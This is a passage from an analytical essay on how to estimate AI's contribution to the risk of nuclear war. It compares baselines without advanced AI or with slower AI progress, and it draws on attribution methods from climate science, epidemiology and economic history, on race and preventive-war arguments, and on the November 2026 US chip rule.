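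The same ambiguity affects a concept from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), the existential risk factor. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* describes this as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and an existential security factor as anything that decreases it. Ord measures a factor's contribution by subtracting the risk at the factor's minimum level from the risk at its present level. One of his examples is war between great powers. He guesses that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if he knew that no such war would happen.

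Analysts could use the same subtraction with nuclear war as the outcome, but they would have to choose a minimum. For great-power war, the minimum is fairly clearly the absence of such a war. For AI, it could be no deep learning, no further progress, or no military use, depending on whether the analyst thinks of AI as a technology, a rate of progress or a set of weapons. This choice sets the baseline, and AI could be a risk factor measured from one minimum and a security factor measured from another.

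### A summer without human emissions

Climate scientists can't observe an Earth without human emissions, so they simulate one. The best-known early example is *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003* (2004) by Peter Stott, Dáithí Stone and Myles Allen. They estimated how much human influence had raised the probability of a summer as hot as that of 2003, which was probably Europe's hottest in about five centuries. They did not try to establish whether emissions had caused that particular summer, which could in principle have happened without them.

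"Human contribution to the European heatwave of 2003" defined the event as an average summer temperature more than 1.6°C above the 1961–1990 mean over a large region of Europe and the Mediterranean. In records going back to 1851, only 2003 had passed that threshold. The paper used a climate model to estimate the probability of passing it with both human and natural influences on the climate (P1), and with only natural influences, such as volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun (P0). It found with more than 90% confidence that human influence had at least doubled the probability. If P1 is at least twice P0, the share attributable to human influence, (P1 − P0)/P1, is at least a half. Climate scientists call this share the fraction of attributable risk, and the same formula gives AI's share of nuclear war risk.

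Climate researchers also have to choose a baseline. Greenhouse gases from human activity have warmed the climate, while sulphate pollution has offset some of that warming. A baseline with only natural influences removes both. Removing only the greenhouse gases would make the imagined Europe cooler, which would lower P0 and raise the share. The equivalent for AI would be a baseline that removes its dangerous military uses but keeps its improvements to warning systems. This would presumably give AI a larger share of the risk than a baseline that removes all AI.

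Part of the method doesn't transfer to AI. The simulated Europe has no greenhouse gases from human activity, but Stott, Stone and Allen did not have to work out how people there would have heated their homes or run their factories without coal, because the physics of a heatwave is the same whatever the reason the gases are missing. Nuclear war depends on what governments want and fear, so the reason AI is missing, and what states have built in its place, could change the risk substantially. The economic historian Robert Fogel faced this harder problem when he imagined America without railroads.

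### Removing the product or the misconduct

In the 1990s, American states sued cigarette companies to recover the cost of treating smokers. The statistician Donald Rubin, who advised the companies' lawyers, argued in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Smoking* (2001) that damages should be calculated by comparing actual medical spending with spending in a world where the companies had behaved properly, rather than a world without smoking. Selling cigarettes was legal, and the states accused the companies of misconduct, such as misleading people about the dangers. Many people would have smoked even without that misconduct.

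Suppose smoking accounts for 10% of a state's medical spending, and spending on smokers' illnesses would have been a fifth lower if the tobacco companies had been honest (both numbers are invented). Removing smoking gives a share of 10%, and removing only the misconduct gives 2%. Rubin's clients benefited from the smaller figure, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. A court deciding what the companies owe for misconduct needs the 2% figure, while a health ministry planning its hospitals needs the 10% figure.

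The distinction could easily matter for AI. If a defence ministry installs warning software without testing it properly, someone judging the ministry's conduct should compare the actual world with one where the ministry tested the software first, and perhaps installed it later. Someone who used a world without AI instead would also wrongly blame the ministry for dangers that remain after careful testing, and credit it with benefits it would have obtained anyway.

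In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2008), Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman raised a more basic objection, that the number of deaths caused by obesity has no definite value until researchers specify the intervention that removes the obesity. The number depends on how people in the imagined population became thinner. Exercise, a better diet and surgery have different effects on mortality even when they produce the same weight loss. Some people also lose weight because they smoke or are ill.

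The objection looks at least as strong for AI. Advanced AI could disappear from armed forces because the nuclear powers agreed to a treaty with inspections, or because a war over Taiwan destroyed the factories that make most advanced chips. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk is 6% in the actual world, 4% in the world with the treaty and 9% in the world with the Taiwan war. AI's share is then one third when the comparison is with the treaty world and −50% when it is with the war world. Armed forces have equally little AI in both imagined worlds, so most of the difference comes from the treaty and the war.

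One reply is that describing a cause differs from evaluating an intervention. In describing their own work, Ezzati and colleagues say that risk assessment compares population health under different levels of exposure, whether or not any existing intervention could achieve them, while intervention analysis estimates the benefits of a particular programme. Judea Pearl defended a stronger version in *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or Is It the Soda?* (2018), arguing that obesity can have a well-defined effect even if nobody can change it directly. Similarly, a geologist can say that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs without explaining how anyone could have stopped it.

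The reply seems right but incomplete. An estimate of AI's share doesn't need a politically realistic way of removing AI, and a historian may have no interest in one. But weight is a single quantity that researchers can measure the same way in everyone, whereas "AI" covers image recognition, targeting software, chatbots and the investment race between companies. An analyst who leaves out the method of removal still has to say which of these are missing from the baseline, what has replaced them, and whether governments know they are gone. If the estimate is meant to support a policy, Hernán and Taubman's demand applies in full, because the policy's side effects are part of what it would do.

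### No unexposed population

Epidemiologists can estimate the relative risk of smoking by comparing deaths among the millions of people who smoke and the millions who don't. Researchers can't make a similar comparison for AI and nuclear war. Some of the nine nuclear-armed states use more AI than others, but a nuclear war between states involves at least two of them, and each reacts to its rivals' AI as well as its own. The whole world is effectively one exposed group, and it has had no nuclear war since deep learning began, so nobody can calculate a relative risk to put into the formulas.

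Health researchers sometimes lack data too. In *Diseases due to unhealthy environments*, Prüss-Ustün, Wolf and colleagues (2016) estimated the disease burden attributable to the environment. About 40% of their total came from surveys asking experts what fraction of each disease was due to the environment. They consulted at least three experts on each disease, and gave them abstracts of the relevant research and a starting estimate pooled from the literature. A survey on AI and nuclear war could use the same format, but there would be no studies of exposed and unexposed populations to send to the experts. Climate scientists also have only one Earth to study, but they can test their models against many years of weather, whereas no model of nuclear war has passed a comparable test.

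A single world can still be informative if its record is long enough. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord notes that humans have survived about 2,000 centuries of natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, which would have been very unlikely if those dangers carried even a 1% risk of extinction per century. The record for AI and nuclear weapons together is about fourteen years, counting from 2012. If the yearly risk of nuclear war had been 0.2%, the chance of no war over that time would have been 97%. If AI had raised the yearly risk to 0.3%, and so accounted for a third of it, the chance would have been 96%.

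## Comparing with a world without advanced AI

The broadest baseline removes every machine-learning system of the deep-learning era and keeps older computing and automation. Most of the work in building it is deciding what else would be different without those systems. An analyst who removes AI's dangers but ignores these other differences will overstate AI's share of the risk.

### Changing as little history as possible

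Tetlock and Belkin proposed six tests for counterfactual arguments in *Counterfactual thought experiments in world politics* (2020), a collection first published in 1996. One test is to change as few well-established historical facts as possible. A historian who asks what would have happened if Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver had not taken a wrong turn in Sarajevo passes this test easily, because everything else about that morning can stay the same.

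The philosopher David Lewis gave a similar idea a more exact form in *Counterfactuals* (1973). On his account, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true if B holds in the worlds most like ours among those where A happened. Kit Fine challenged this with the claim that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. The claim seems true, but a world where he pressed it and a wire failed would look far more like ours than a world in ruins, so Lewis's account seemed to imply that the wire would have failed. Lewis answered in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979) that the most similar worlds match ours exactly until shortly before the change, then depart from natural law only as much as needed to bring it about, and that rough resemblance afterwards counts for little or nothing.

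An analyst can easily make the failed-wire mistake with AI by removing it but keeping the arsenals, alliances and crises that people now forecast for 2040. This forces the later history to resemble ours, and those forecasts already include AI's effects. The two worlds should match until the branch date, and after that the analyst has to work out how the world without AI would develop.

The rule is hard to apply to a general-purpose technology because no small change would remove it. Deep learning grew out of graphics chips made for video games, huge collections of images and text on the internet, and statistical methods that were decades old. All of these were in place by 2012, so removing one researcher or one contest would probably have delayed AI by only a year or two. Removing the chips or the internet would have changed far more than AI. The worlds with and without AI also become more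 different every year. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists roundtable, Ankit Panda suggests that AI may spread as electricity and aviation did, shaping geopolitics and warfare over a long period. If so, the politics of a world without AI would be hard to describe confidently, as would those of a twentieth century without electricity.

The least disruptive way to remove AI is probably to suppose that neural networks stopped improving soon after 2012, however much data and computing power researchers gave them. This changes one technical fact and leaves every government, company and chip factory as it was. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, distinguishes "miracle" counterfactuals of this kind from "plausible" ones and thinks each has its uses. A miracle is acceptable here because the aim is to isolate AI's effect, and a treaty or war that removed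 AI would have other effects too. The scenario should also specify that governments know neural networks have stopped improving, because otherwise they might still race for a breakthrough.

### What disappears and what takes its place

A world without advanced AI would lack several dangers, including the race to develop it and the fear of falling permanently behind. The Federation of American Scientists puts capital investment in AI data centres at more than $400 billion, compared with less than $50 billion for the Manhattan Project. Competition on this scale has created new disputes between governments, such as those over American limits on exports of advanced chips. A world without advanced AI would also lack AI-aided weapons. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, mentions Russian speculation about uncrewed bombers carrying nuclear weapons.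 He also warns that fast, AI-driven conventional war could push states to launch on warning or to give commanders advance authority to launch.

Most of these dangers also have other causes, so without advanced AI they would be smaller but would not disappear. China claimed Taiwan long before deep learning, and the island's factories would still make chips for the world's phones. The effect of removing AI is harder to judge for Russia's Sarmat missile. Geist and Lohn describe how Russian leaders, worried that the United States could find their mobile missiles, reinvested in large silo-based ones. Silos are easier targets, which strengthens the incentive to launch early. Progress in AI contributed to that decision, but so did American missile defences and precise conventional weapons, so Russia might well have built the Sarmat anyway.

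When an analyst removes a cause from a scenario, something else usually takes its place. Lebow gives the example of Mikhail Gorbachev's part in ending the Cold War. To judge how much Gorbachev mattered, a historian has to study the men who might have led the Soviet Union instead, such as Grishin, Romanov and Ligachev, and infer what each would have done. An analyst estimating AI's share of nuclear war risk likewise has to infer what would take AI's place.

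Armed forces wanted most of what AI offers long before it was available. Geist and Lohn note that they had sought better analysis of surveillance data, autonomous sensors and automatic target recognition for decades. Without deep learning, they would presumably have kept improving older signal processing and rule-based software, and hired more image analysts. Such methods can handle complex tasks. McDonnell and colleagues describe an American air-defence network, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, that from the late 1950s combined data from hundreds of radars and directed fighters and missiles towards incoming bombers. Other arms races would also continue. Hypersonic missiles shorten decision time with or without AI, and some of the money now going into military AI might go into missile defence or anti-satellite weapons.

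### Fogel's railroads

Robert Fogel's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) is the best-known attempt to measure a technology's importance by asking what would have replaced it. Many historians believed railroads had been indispensable to American growth. Fogel took the goods that railroads carried in 1890 and estimated what it would have cost to move them between the same places by river, lake, canal and wagon. He called the extra cost the social saving. It included the cost of slower and less reliable transport, such as cargo lost on the way and the larger stocks merchants would have needed when ice closed the canals.

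Fogel put the social saving at about 2.7% of America's output in 1890 for farm products and under 5% for all freight. When he allowed for Americans adapting by building about 5,000 miles of extra canals and improving roads, the figure for farm products fell below 2%.

Applied to AI, this method compares the risk from each use of AI with the risk from its best substitute. Suppose (with invented numbers) that AI-aided targeting adds 0.05 percentage points to the annual risk of nuclear war, compared with having no targeting software, and that older software with more analysts would have added 0.03. AI then contributes only the difference, 0.02 points.

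The main criticism of Fogel is that railroads changed things he held fixed, including where Americans settled and how large their factories grew. Paul David made this argument in *Transport Innovation and Economic Growth* (1969), as did other critics. A calculation that sends the same goods between the same towns misses those effects. *Growth Off the Rails* (2024), by Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg, allows railroads to influence where manufacturing expanded and finds a much larger gain than earlier estimates did.

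An estimate of AI's share can easily have the same flaw. The first workshop for Geist and Lohn's report started from the premise that geopolitics is easier to predict than AI. The organisers supplied scenarios, such as Pakistan successfully using tactical nuclear weapons against an invading Indian force, and participants looked for uses of AI that the states involved might want. This is a sensible method for a workshop, but it leaves out any rivalry that AI itself has created. Fogel's omission made railroads look less important than they were, but the equivalent omission for AI could bias the share in either direction, since AI might intensify some rivalries and ease others.

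Jon Elster raised a different problem in *Logic and Society* (1978). Fogel had suggested that without railroads, engineers might have developed motor vehicles sooner. Elster replied that a theory of invention good enough to predict earlier cars would probably predict railroads too, contradicting the assumption that there were none. Similarly, a theory that predicts what armed forces would have invented in place of AI might well predict AI. A safer baseline limits the substitutes to technologies that already existed at the branch date and improvements that don't depend on learning from data.

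### Protection that disappears too

A world without AI also lacks whatever protection AI provides. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that AI could find faulty or compromised parts in nuclear weapons before anyone installs them, detect intruders in command networks, and reconnect those networks after an attack. It could also speed up intelligence. At the start of the Cuban missile crisis, at least 36 hours passed after an American aircraft photographed Soviet forces on the island before senior officials heard about it. The researchers also suggest training an AI adviser to favour de-escalation, because they think the steps most of President Kennedy's advisers recommended would have led to nuclear war.

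These benefits should also be compared with those of the systems that would be used in AI's place. A world without AI would still have automated warning systems that produce false alarms. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, MIT nuclear strategist Austin Long accepts that AI could cause a false alarm but thinks the risk is "likely modest" compared with that of the existing semi-automated system. Estimating AI's effect requires the difference between the two error rates, which nobody has published.

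Speed may not always be protective either. One panellist at the same roundtable pointed out that delay can help calm a crisis by giving diplomats time to talk. AI's benefit to verification is also uncertain. McDonnell and colleagues cite a study by Jane Vaynman which found that AI could improve treaty monitoring, but that the benefits are somewhat overstated because its accuracy is unclear and it tends to fail in unfamiliar conditions. There is also less to verify now that New START is no longer in force.

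All these changes fit into the formula for the share. Let C be the cumulative hazard common to both worlds, A the hazard from AI's dangers, S the hazard from whatever replaces those uses of AI, and L the hazard that AI's protections remove. The actual world's hazard is C + A. The baseline's is C + S + L, because it has the substitutes and lacks the protections. So

$$\text{share} = \frac{A - S - L}{C + A}.$$

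In the table below, C is 3% and A is 3% throughout.

| Substitutes, S | Lost protection, L | Actual world, C + A | Baseline, C + S + L | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 6% | 3% | 1/2 |
| 2% | 0% | 6% | 5% | 1/6 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 6% | 5.5% | 1/12 |
| 2% | 2% | 6% | 7% | −1/6 |

*All values invented.*

An analyst who removes only AI's dangers gets the first row. S and L are easy to underrate because estimating them means imagining things that never happened. Lebow describes an experiment in which he and Tetlock asked foreign-policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and when every more violent outcome became impossible. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the experts thought the outcome was much less certain when they considered the violent alternatives. Someone who thinks through how a world without AI could still reach nuclear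 war will probably estimate a higher P0 than someone who only asks how much safer that world would be.

### Whether AI raises or lowers the risk

RAND held three workshops in May and June 2017, with 15 to 19 participants each, and Geist and Lohn reported on them in 2018. Participants appeared to agree that advanced AI could seriously weaken strategic stability, but disagreed about how. Geist and Lohn sorted expert opinion into three camps. "Complacents" thought the tasks that would upset the nuclear balance were too hard for AI. "Alarmists" thought AI might manage those tasks, or seem to, and that either would be dangerous. "Subversionists" emphasised that opponents could trick or hack AI, which might be stabilising or destabilising. For example, a state that could fool an enemy's tracking software would have less reason to fear for its missiles.

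Geist and Lohn also considered an "AI winter", in which development stalls, and concluded that the nuclear environment would change only slightly from that of 2018. This scenario is close to a no-AI baseline with a branch date of 2018. But their conclusion compares the scenario with 2018 without giving a probability of war for either.

The workshops are now mainly of historical interest. Geist and Lohn thought that an AI able to advise leaders on escalation, at least in some respects, could plausibly exist by 2040, and researchers already run language models through simulated nuclear crises. The AI engineers who attended were also probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues, so the report may underrepresent the Complacents. The World Economic Forum's 2018 summary, *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war*, adds that the researchers thought AI might eventually become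 reliable enough to make the world safer. They considered this far off and expected the years before it to be especially dangerous.

McDonnell and colleagues, of the American research organisation CNA, studied how AI might affect nuclear risk in a 2023 report for the State Department. They looked ahead to about 2035 and held two workshops on how American, Russian and Chinese forces with AI might interact in a crisis. They found ways AI could raise or lower nuclear risk, and five areas, including missile defence and planning, where the direction of its effect was unclear. They couldn't conclude whether the net effect would be good or bad, because it would depend on what countries did with AI and how well they did it.

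The report's scope also limits its usefulness for this baseline. The CNA team defined nuclear risk to include a nuclear strike that fails, so some of their mechanisms concern whether a weapon works and may have little effect on the chance of war. They also left out arms racing, one of the main things a no-AI baseline removes. They took a lesson from an older theory in international relations, which held that war is more likely when the dominant weapons favour attack. The theory lost support because scholars couldn't agree on which technologies favoured attack. Barbed wire, for example, helps defenders but can also help an attacker hold captured ground.

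Researchers still disagree about whether AI raises or lowers the risk. Horowitz, writing for a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable in spring 2026, sets out both cases. Machine-learning software for early warning would have to train on simulated attacks, and a government that trusted it completely might remove the officers who could catch its mistakes. On the other hand, armed forces want systems that work and test them strictly, and leaders want to keep control over escalation. Software might also prevent errors that tired or badly trained people make. Horowitz thinks there is no evidence yet that could settle the dispute.

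*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay by Leo Keay for the British defence institute RUSI, argues that AI could be stabilising as a tool for analysis. Keay ran a language model through hundreds of simulated conflicts, including one over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear first use tended to come when a state was about to lose a conventional campaign, well before its survival was at stake. Leaders who had explored many such simulations might avoid the paths that lead to nuclear use. But this is a proposal for how to use AI, and the simulations can't show that leaders would follow the advice. The finding about first use also gives some support to the pessimists, because AI that made conventional defeats quicker or more common could put states in that position more often.

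Horowitz himself thinks AI's effect may change over time. When a technology is new, people tend to trust it too much. He cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag and followed its advice even when fully reliable indicators contradicted it. After some failures, people may trust the technology too little and miss its benefits, until experience brings their trust into line with its performance.

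If Horowitz is right, the choice of period could change the sign of AI's share as well as its size. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the yearly hazard is 0.2% in the baseline, and that with AI it is 0.3% for ten years and 0.15% afterwards. AI's share is then a third over ten years, zero over thirty and about −7% over forty. Two analysts who agree on the hazard in every year could therefore disagree about whether AI raises or lowers the risk, because they chose different periods.

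The share is negative only if S + L is greater than A. Whether it is depends heavily on how much of the baseline's risk comes from errors that AI could prevent. Suppose the baseline's hazard is 5%, false alarms and misread intelligence contribute one percentage point of that, and AI would halve their contribution. AI's protections would then remove half a point of risk, so the share would be negative only if AI's dangers exceeded those of its substitutes by less than half a point. If Podvig is right that the 1983 alarm was less dangerous than people think, false alarms may account for little of the risk. AI would then have less to prevent, although its own false alarms would also matter less.

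The protective uses would also have to reach the states that need them. Horowitz expects governments that doubt their second-strike capability, perhaps including North Korea and Pakistan, to be the most tempted by risky automation. Better American warning software would do little to offset the risk from those governments' automation.

A positive share seems more likely for the next decade or two, because fear of AI can raise the risk before any system works, while protective software helps only once it works and is in service. American commanders have also been more cautious about AI in nuclear operations than elsewhere, which delays some of the benefits along with the dangers. The best reason to doubt a large positive share is substitution. Without advanced AI, states that worry about their missiles would still worry about satellites, missile defences and precise conventional weapons, so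 A may not be much greater than S.

### What this baseline can inform

This baseline suits someone who wants to know how much AI matters to nuclear danger overall. A foundation might use it to compare AI with other sources of risk, such as missile defence or the collapse of arms control, provided it removes each source from the baseline in the same way and allows for what might replace it.

The result isn't an estimate of how much risk any available policy would remove. No government can undo the progress in neural networks since 2012, and a treaty on launch decisions or a limit on chip exports would affect only part of A and would have side effects. If AI's share is a third, a particular policy might remove a tenth of the risk or none of it.

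Because the share is a net figure, reducing AI's dangers can lower the risk of nuclear war even when the share is negative. In the last row of the table, where the share is −1/6, a policy that halved those dangers and kept the protections would reduce the risk from 6% to 4.5%.

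## Comparing with slower AI progress

Governments and companies can still change how fast AI develops, so a baseline with slower progress is closer to a choice they might make than a baseline without advanced AI is. "Slower" can mean at least three things: the most disruptive period of AI development starts later, it starts on time but lasts longer, or AI stops improving at a lower level of capability. These worlds can have very different risks of nuclear war, and some may be more dangerous than the actual world.

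### Why fast progress might lead to war

War destroys lives and wealth, so some settlement would usually be better for both sides than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach one. They may not trust each other to keep the bargain later, which is known as a commitment problem. They may have private information about their own strength and a motive to misrepresent it. Or the dispute may be over something they can't divide, though Fearon thought this rarely mattered much.

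In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Cotton-Barratt applies these reasons to a period in which AI automates scientific research and military technology changes much faster than it does now. A country about to build weapons that would leave its rivals helpless could promise not to use them, but the weapons would remove the fear of retaliation that normally enforces such promises. A rival that foresaw this might attack while it still could. Faster research would also give each side more knowledge that the other lacks. Leaders would have less time to understand an unfamiliar situation, so they might start a war by mistake.

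People have considered preventive war over new technology before. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy* that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, so these cases are evidence that fear of a rising rival makes people consider war, but weaker evidence that it makes them start one.

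Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a race would increase the danger. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every cognitive task, and a state races if its AI policy mainly aims to reach AGI first. A race would raise tensions and leave less time to calm crises or negotiate. For instance, China and the United States might need years to reach an agreement that gave the likely loser a reason not to attack, and better AI could speed this up only to a limited extent.

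In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could easily disagree about who was ahead and both expect to win a war. A race would also worsen tensions over Taiwan and its chip factories.

They have doubts about preventive war, though. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not end the rival's programme, and it's hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. They think an attack would be much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also quote President Trump proclaiming that whoever wins AI wins, so leaders may be becoming less dismissive of superintelligence. Analysts dispute whether AI could disarm a nuclear power, but leaders would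 act on their own beliefs about this.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. Cotton-Barratt suggests that, before looking at any mechanism, one might think rapid AI progress equally likely to cut the yearly risk tenfold or raise it tenfold. Even that would be alarming, because it raises the expected risk. If the ordinary risk is 0.2% a year (an invented figure), the two possibilities are 0.02% and 2%, which average about 1%, five times the ordinary risk.

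### Delaying the danger or reducing it

If these arguments are right, the added risk would be concentrated in the years when one state seems about to pull far ahead. As an invented example, suppose the ordinary hazard is 0.2% a year and a dangerous transition adds 0.5% a year for the eight years from 2030 to 2037. Over the 24 years from 2027 to 2050, the ordinary hazard adds up to 4.8% and the transition adds 4%, for a cumulative hazard of 8.8%.

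Suppose the transition starts fifteen years later in the baseline. It then runs from 2045 to 2052, with six of its eight years inside the period, so the cumulative hazard is 7.8% and the share is 11%. The delayed transition is just as dangerous, and the share is above zero only because two of its years fall after the end date. If the period is extended to 2060, it includes the whole transition in both worlds, so the cumulative hazard is 10.8% in each and the share is zero.

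| World | Added danger | Hazard to 2050 | Share to 2050 | Hazard to 2060 | Share to 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world | 0.5% a year, 2030–2037 | 8.8% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Later start | 0.5% a year, 2045–2052 | 7.8% | 11% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Longer transition, same yearly danger | 0.5% a year, 2030–2045 | 12.8% | −45% | 14.8% | −37% |
| Longer transition, with adaptation | 0.15% a year, 2030–2045 | 7.2% | 18% | 9.2% | 15% |
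| Ceiling below the dangerous level | None | 4.8% | 45% | 6.8% | 37% |
| Ceiling partway through | 0.2% a year from 2030 onward | 9.0% | −2% | 13.0% | −20% |

*All values invented. Each share compares the actual world with the world in that row.*

The effect of a longer transition depends on how much danger it adds each year. If the transition takes sixteen years and each year is as dangerous as before, the added hazard doubles to 8% and the share is −45%. If states use the extra time to adapt, and this cuts the added danger to 0.15% a year, the added hazard is only 2.4% and the share is 18%. Doubling the transition lowers the risk only if it cuts the added danger by more than half, to below 0.25% a year.

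Nick Bostrom made a related distinction between state risks and step risks in *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk builds up the longer the world stays in some condition, while a step risk comes from making a particular change, however long the change takes. Bostrom's example of a step risk is crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. Someone who thinks of the AI transition as a state risk will want to get through it quickly, while someone who thinks of it as a step risk will want enough time to find the dangers.

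A lower ceiling on AI progress could be the safest kind of slowdown if progress stops before AI can threaten anyone's security, because the dangerous transition then never happens. It could also be one of the more dangerous kinds if progress stops partway through that transition, since governments may spend decades unsure whether a rival is close to a breakthrough. In the last row, the added danger in any one year is less than half what it is in the actual world, but it never ends.

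A delay can be valuable even if it only postpones the danger. People would have fifteen more years before the danger arrived, and governments could use them to prepare. If preparation cut the added danger of the later transition from 0.5% to 0.3% a year, the hazard to 2060 would fall from 10.8% to 9.2% and the share would be 15%. So an analyst using this baseline should state what they assume governments would do with the extra time.

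### Whether a longer transition is safer

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* about whether the speed of AI progress is the problem. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when states can't tell what their rivals' AI can do and assume the worst. She cites the period from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. On this view, a slower transition means more years of exposure to this danger, as in the third row of the table.

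Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks the speed of AI progress is destabilising because competitors cut corners. He notes that AI companies used to hold some models back for many months before release, while outside testing now typically lasts from a few days to a few weeks. This evidence may be of limited relevance to nuclear forces, because it comes from commercial products and American commanders have been more cautious with nuclear systems. But it suggests that a longer transition would leave more time for testing.

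Kreps argues for progress that is open as well as fast. She assumes that governments can see how well their rivals' models perform and how much computing power goes into training them. A race would probably make such openness less likely, since states would have more reason to keep their methods secret. The Cold War precedent is also ambiguous. It suggests that an unfamiliar technology is most dangerous in its early years, but the superpowers may have needed those years to learn how to manage it. If so, faster weapons development would have left them less time to learn.

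Slower change could, in theory, reduce the danger more than proportionally. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that a state gaining power can make concessions that keep its rival from attacking, as long as power doesn't shift too much at once. War becomes rational for the weakening state when the shift is so large and quick that no concession available today can make up for it. If the same total shift took sixteen years instead of eight, this motive for war might disappear, but the danger from ambiguity might not fall at all. Whether the longer transition is safer therefore depends partly on which of the two accounts for more of the added hazard.

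AI could also make peace easier to keep. Rendall and colleagues mention that it might reduce misperception and let states make binding commitments. Cotton-Barratt describes AI inspectors that could check a rival's activities without revealing its secrets, and AI arbiters that both sides trust to enforce a treaty. These would directly address private information and commitment problems.

If such tools made the world safer after the transition, delaying AI would also delay their benefits. Suppose the ordinary hazard falls from 0.2% to 0.1% a year once the transition ends (these figures are also invented). The actual world's hazard to 2050 is then 7.5%, because it has thirteen safer years. The world with the fifteen-year delay has no safer years before 2050, so its hazard stays at 7.8% and AI's share falls from 11% to −4%.

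Cotton-Barratt expects the dangers to arrive before the tools are good enough and trusted enough to help, and favours developing the tools faster. That order seems right, since a government could fear a rival's AI because of a rumour but would want years of experience before letting an AI arbitrate a treaty. A baseline that speeds up these tools while slowing military applications would have a lower P0 than one that slows everything equally, so it needs its own estimate.

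A temporary pause is riskier than a lasting slowdown. Cotton-Barratt thinks a lasting slowdown would help, although it's hard to identify actions that would cause one. He thinks a pause could make the period after it more explosive, especially if some states kept working in secret. For example, suppose a pause moved the start of the transition from 2030 to 2035 but shortened it to four years, each with an added danger of 1.2%. The hazard to 2050 would rise from 8.8% to 9.6%. A well-timed pause could still be worthwhile if governments used it to reach a common understanding of their situation.

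### Who slows down

The calculations so far treat AI progress as having a single speed, but one country may slow down while another doesn't. This changes the balance of power as well as when capabilities arrive. A country that slows itself may let its rivals catch up or overtake it, while slowing a rival widens its own lead. If all the leading countries slow down together, the balance may hardly change.

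Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game between two countries to explain why each might refuse to slow down alone. On the view they oppose, a country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Only the order of these numbers matters. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. They lower the score for a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the score for racing alone to 3 because the winner may not gain lasting dominance. A country that expects its rival to hold back now gains nothing by racing, but one that expects its rival to race still does better by racing too, since it scores 1 instead of 0.

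So restraint depends heavily on what each side expects of the other. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) uses a model to suggest that incentives will favour acceleration until states can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks. Without a way to coordinate, a baseline in which everyone slows down needs an explanation of why nobody defects. An analyst could instead assume that progress is technically harder, as in the world without advanced AI, but the result would be of little use for assessing a treaty.

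How much a race adds to the risk in the actual world is also unclear. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence and think much of the talk of a race comes from American companies and officials. They note that the American government has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports, which a government determined to win a race would be unlikely to do. If they are right, a baseline without a race would remove less danger than many people expect, although talk of a race could still start one.

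### The November 2026 chip rule

The United States has since tightened its controls on advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been able to use in foreign data centres without importing them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. It also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for certain American-owned buyers.

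The rule could slow Chinese AI considerably. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), people familiar with the matter said that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least a year if it lost all access to overseas computing. Another Chinese company, Z.AI, missed its planned November release of the GLM-5.5 model. One source attributed the delay partly to American companies' safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The source also said the chip rule could push the release into 2027.

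This is good evidence that government policy can change the pace of AI development, but Chinese capabilities won't necessarily advance at half the speed. Moonshot's estimate assumes a complete loss of access, whereas the rule requires licences, which officials might grant. Companies also adapt. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (a measure of a model's size), and said a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. Such adaptations would make up for some of the lost progress, just as substitutes would partly replace AI in a world without it.

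Slower Chinese progress could raise or lower nuclear risk. It might delay dangerous military capabilities in China. A larger American lead might also give the United States room to slow down and make its own systems safer, as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024. Rendall and colleagues object that his argument seems to assume China would not start a preventive war while the United States pulled ahead. Large shifts of power are the main reason to think fast progress is dangerous, so slowing only the weaker side could increase the danger that side faces and its temptation to act.

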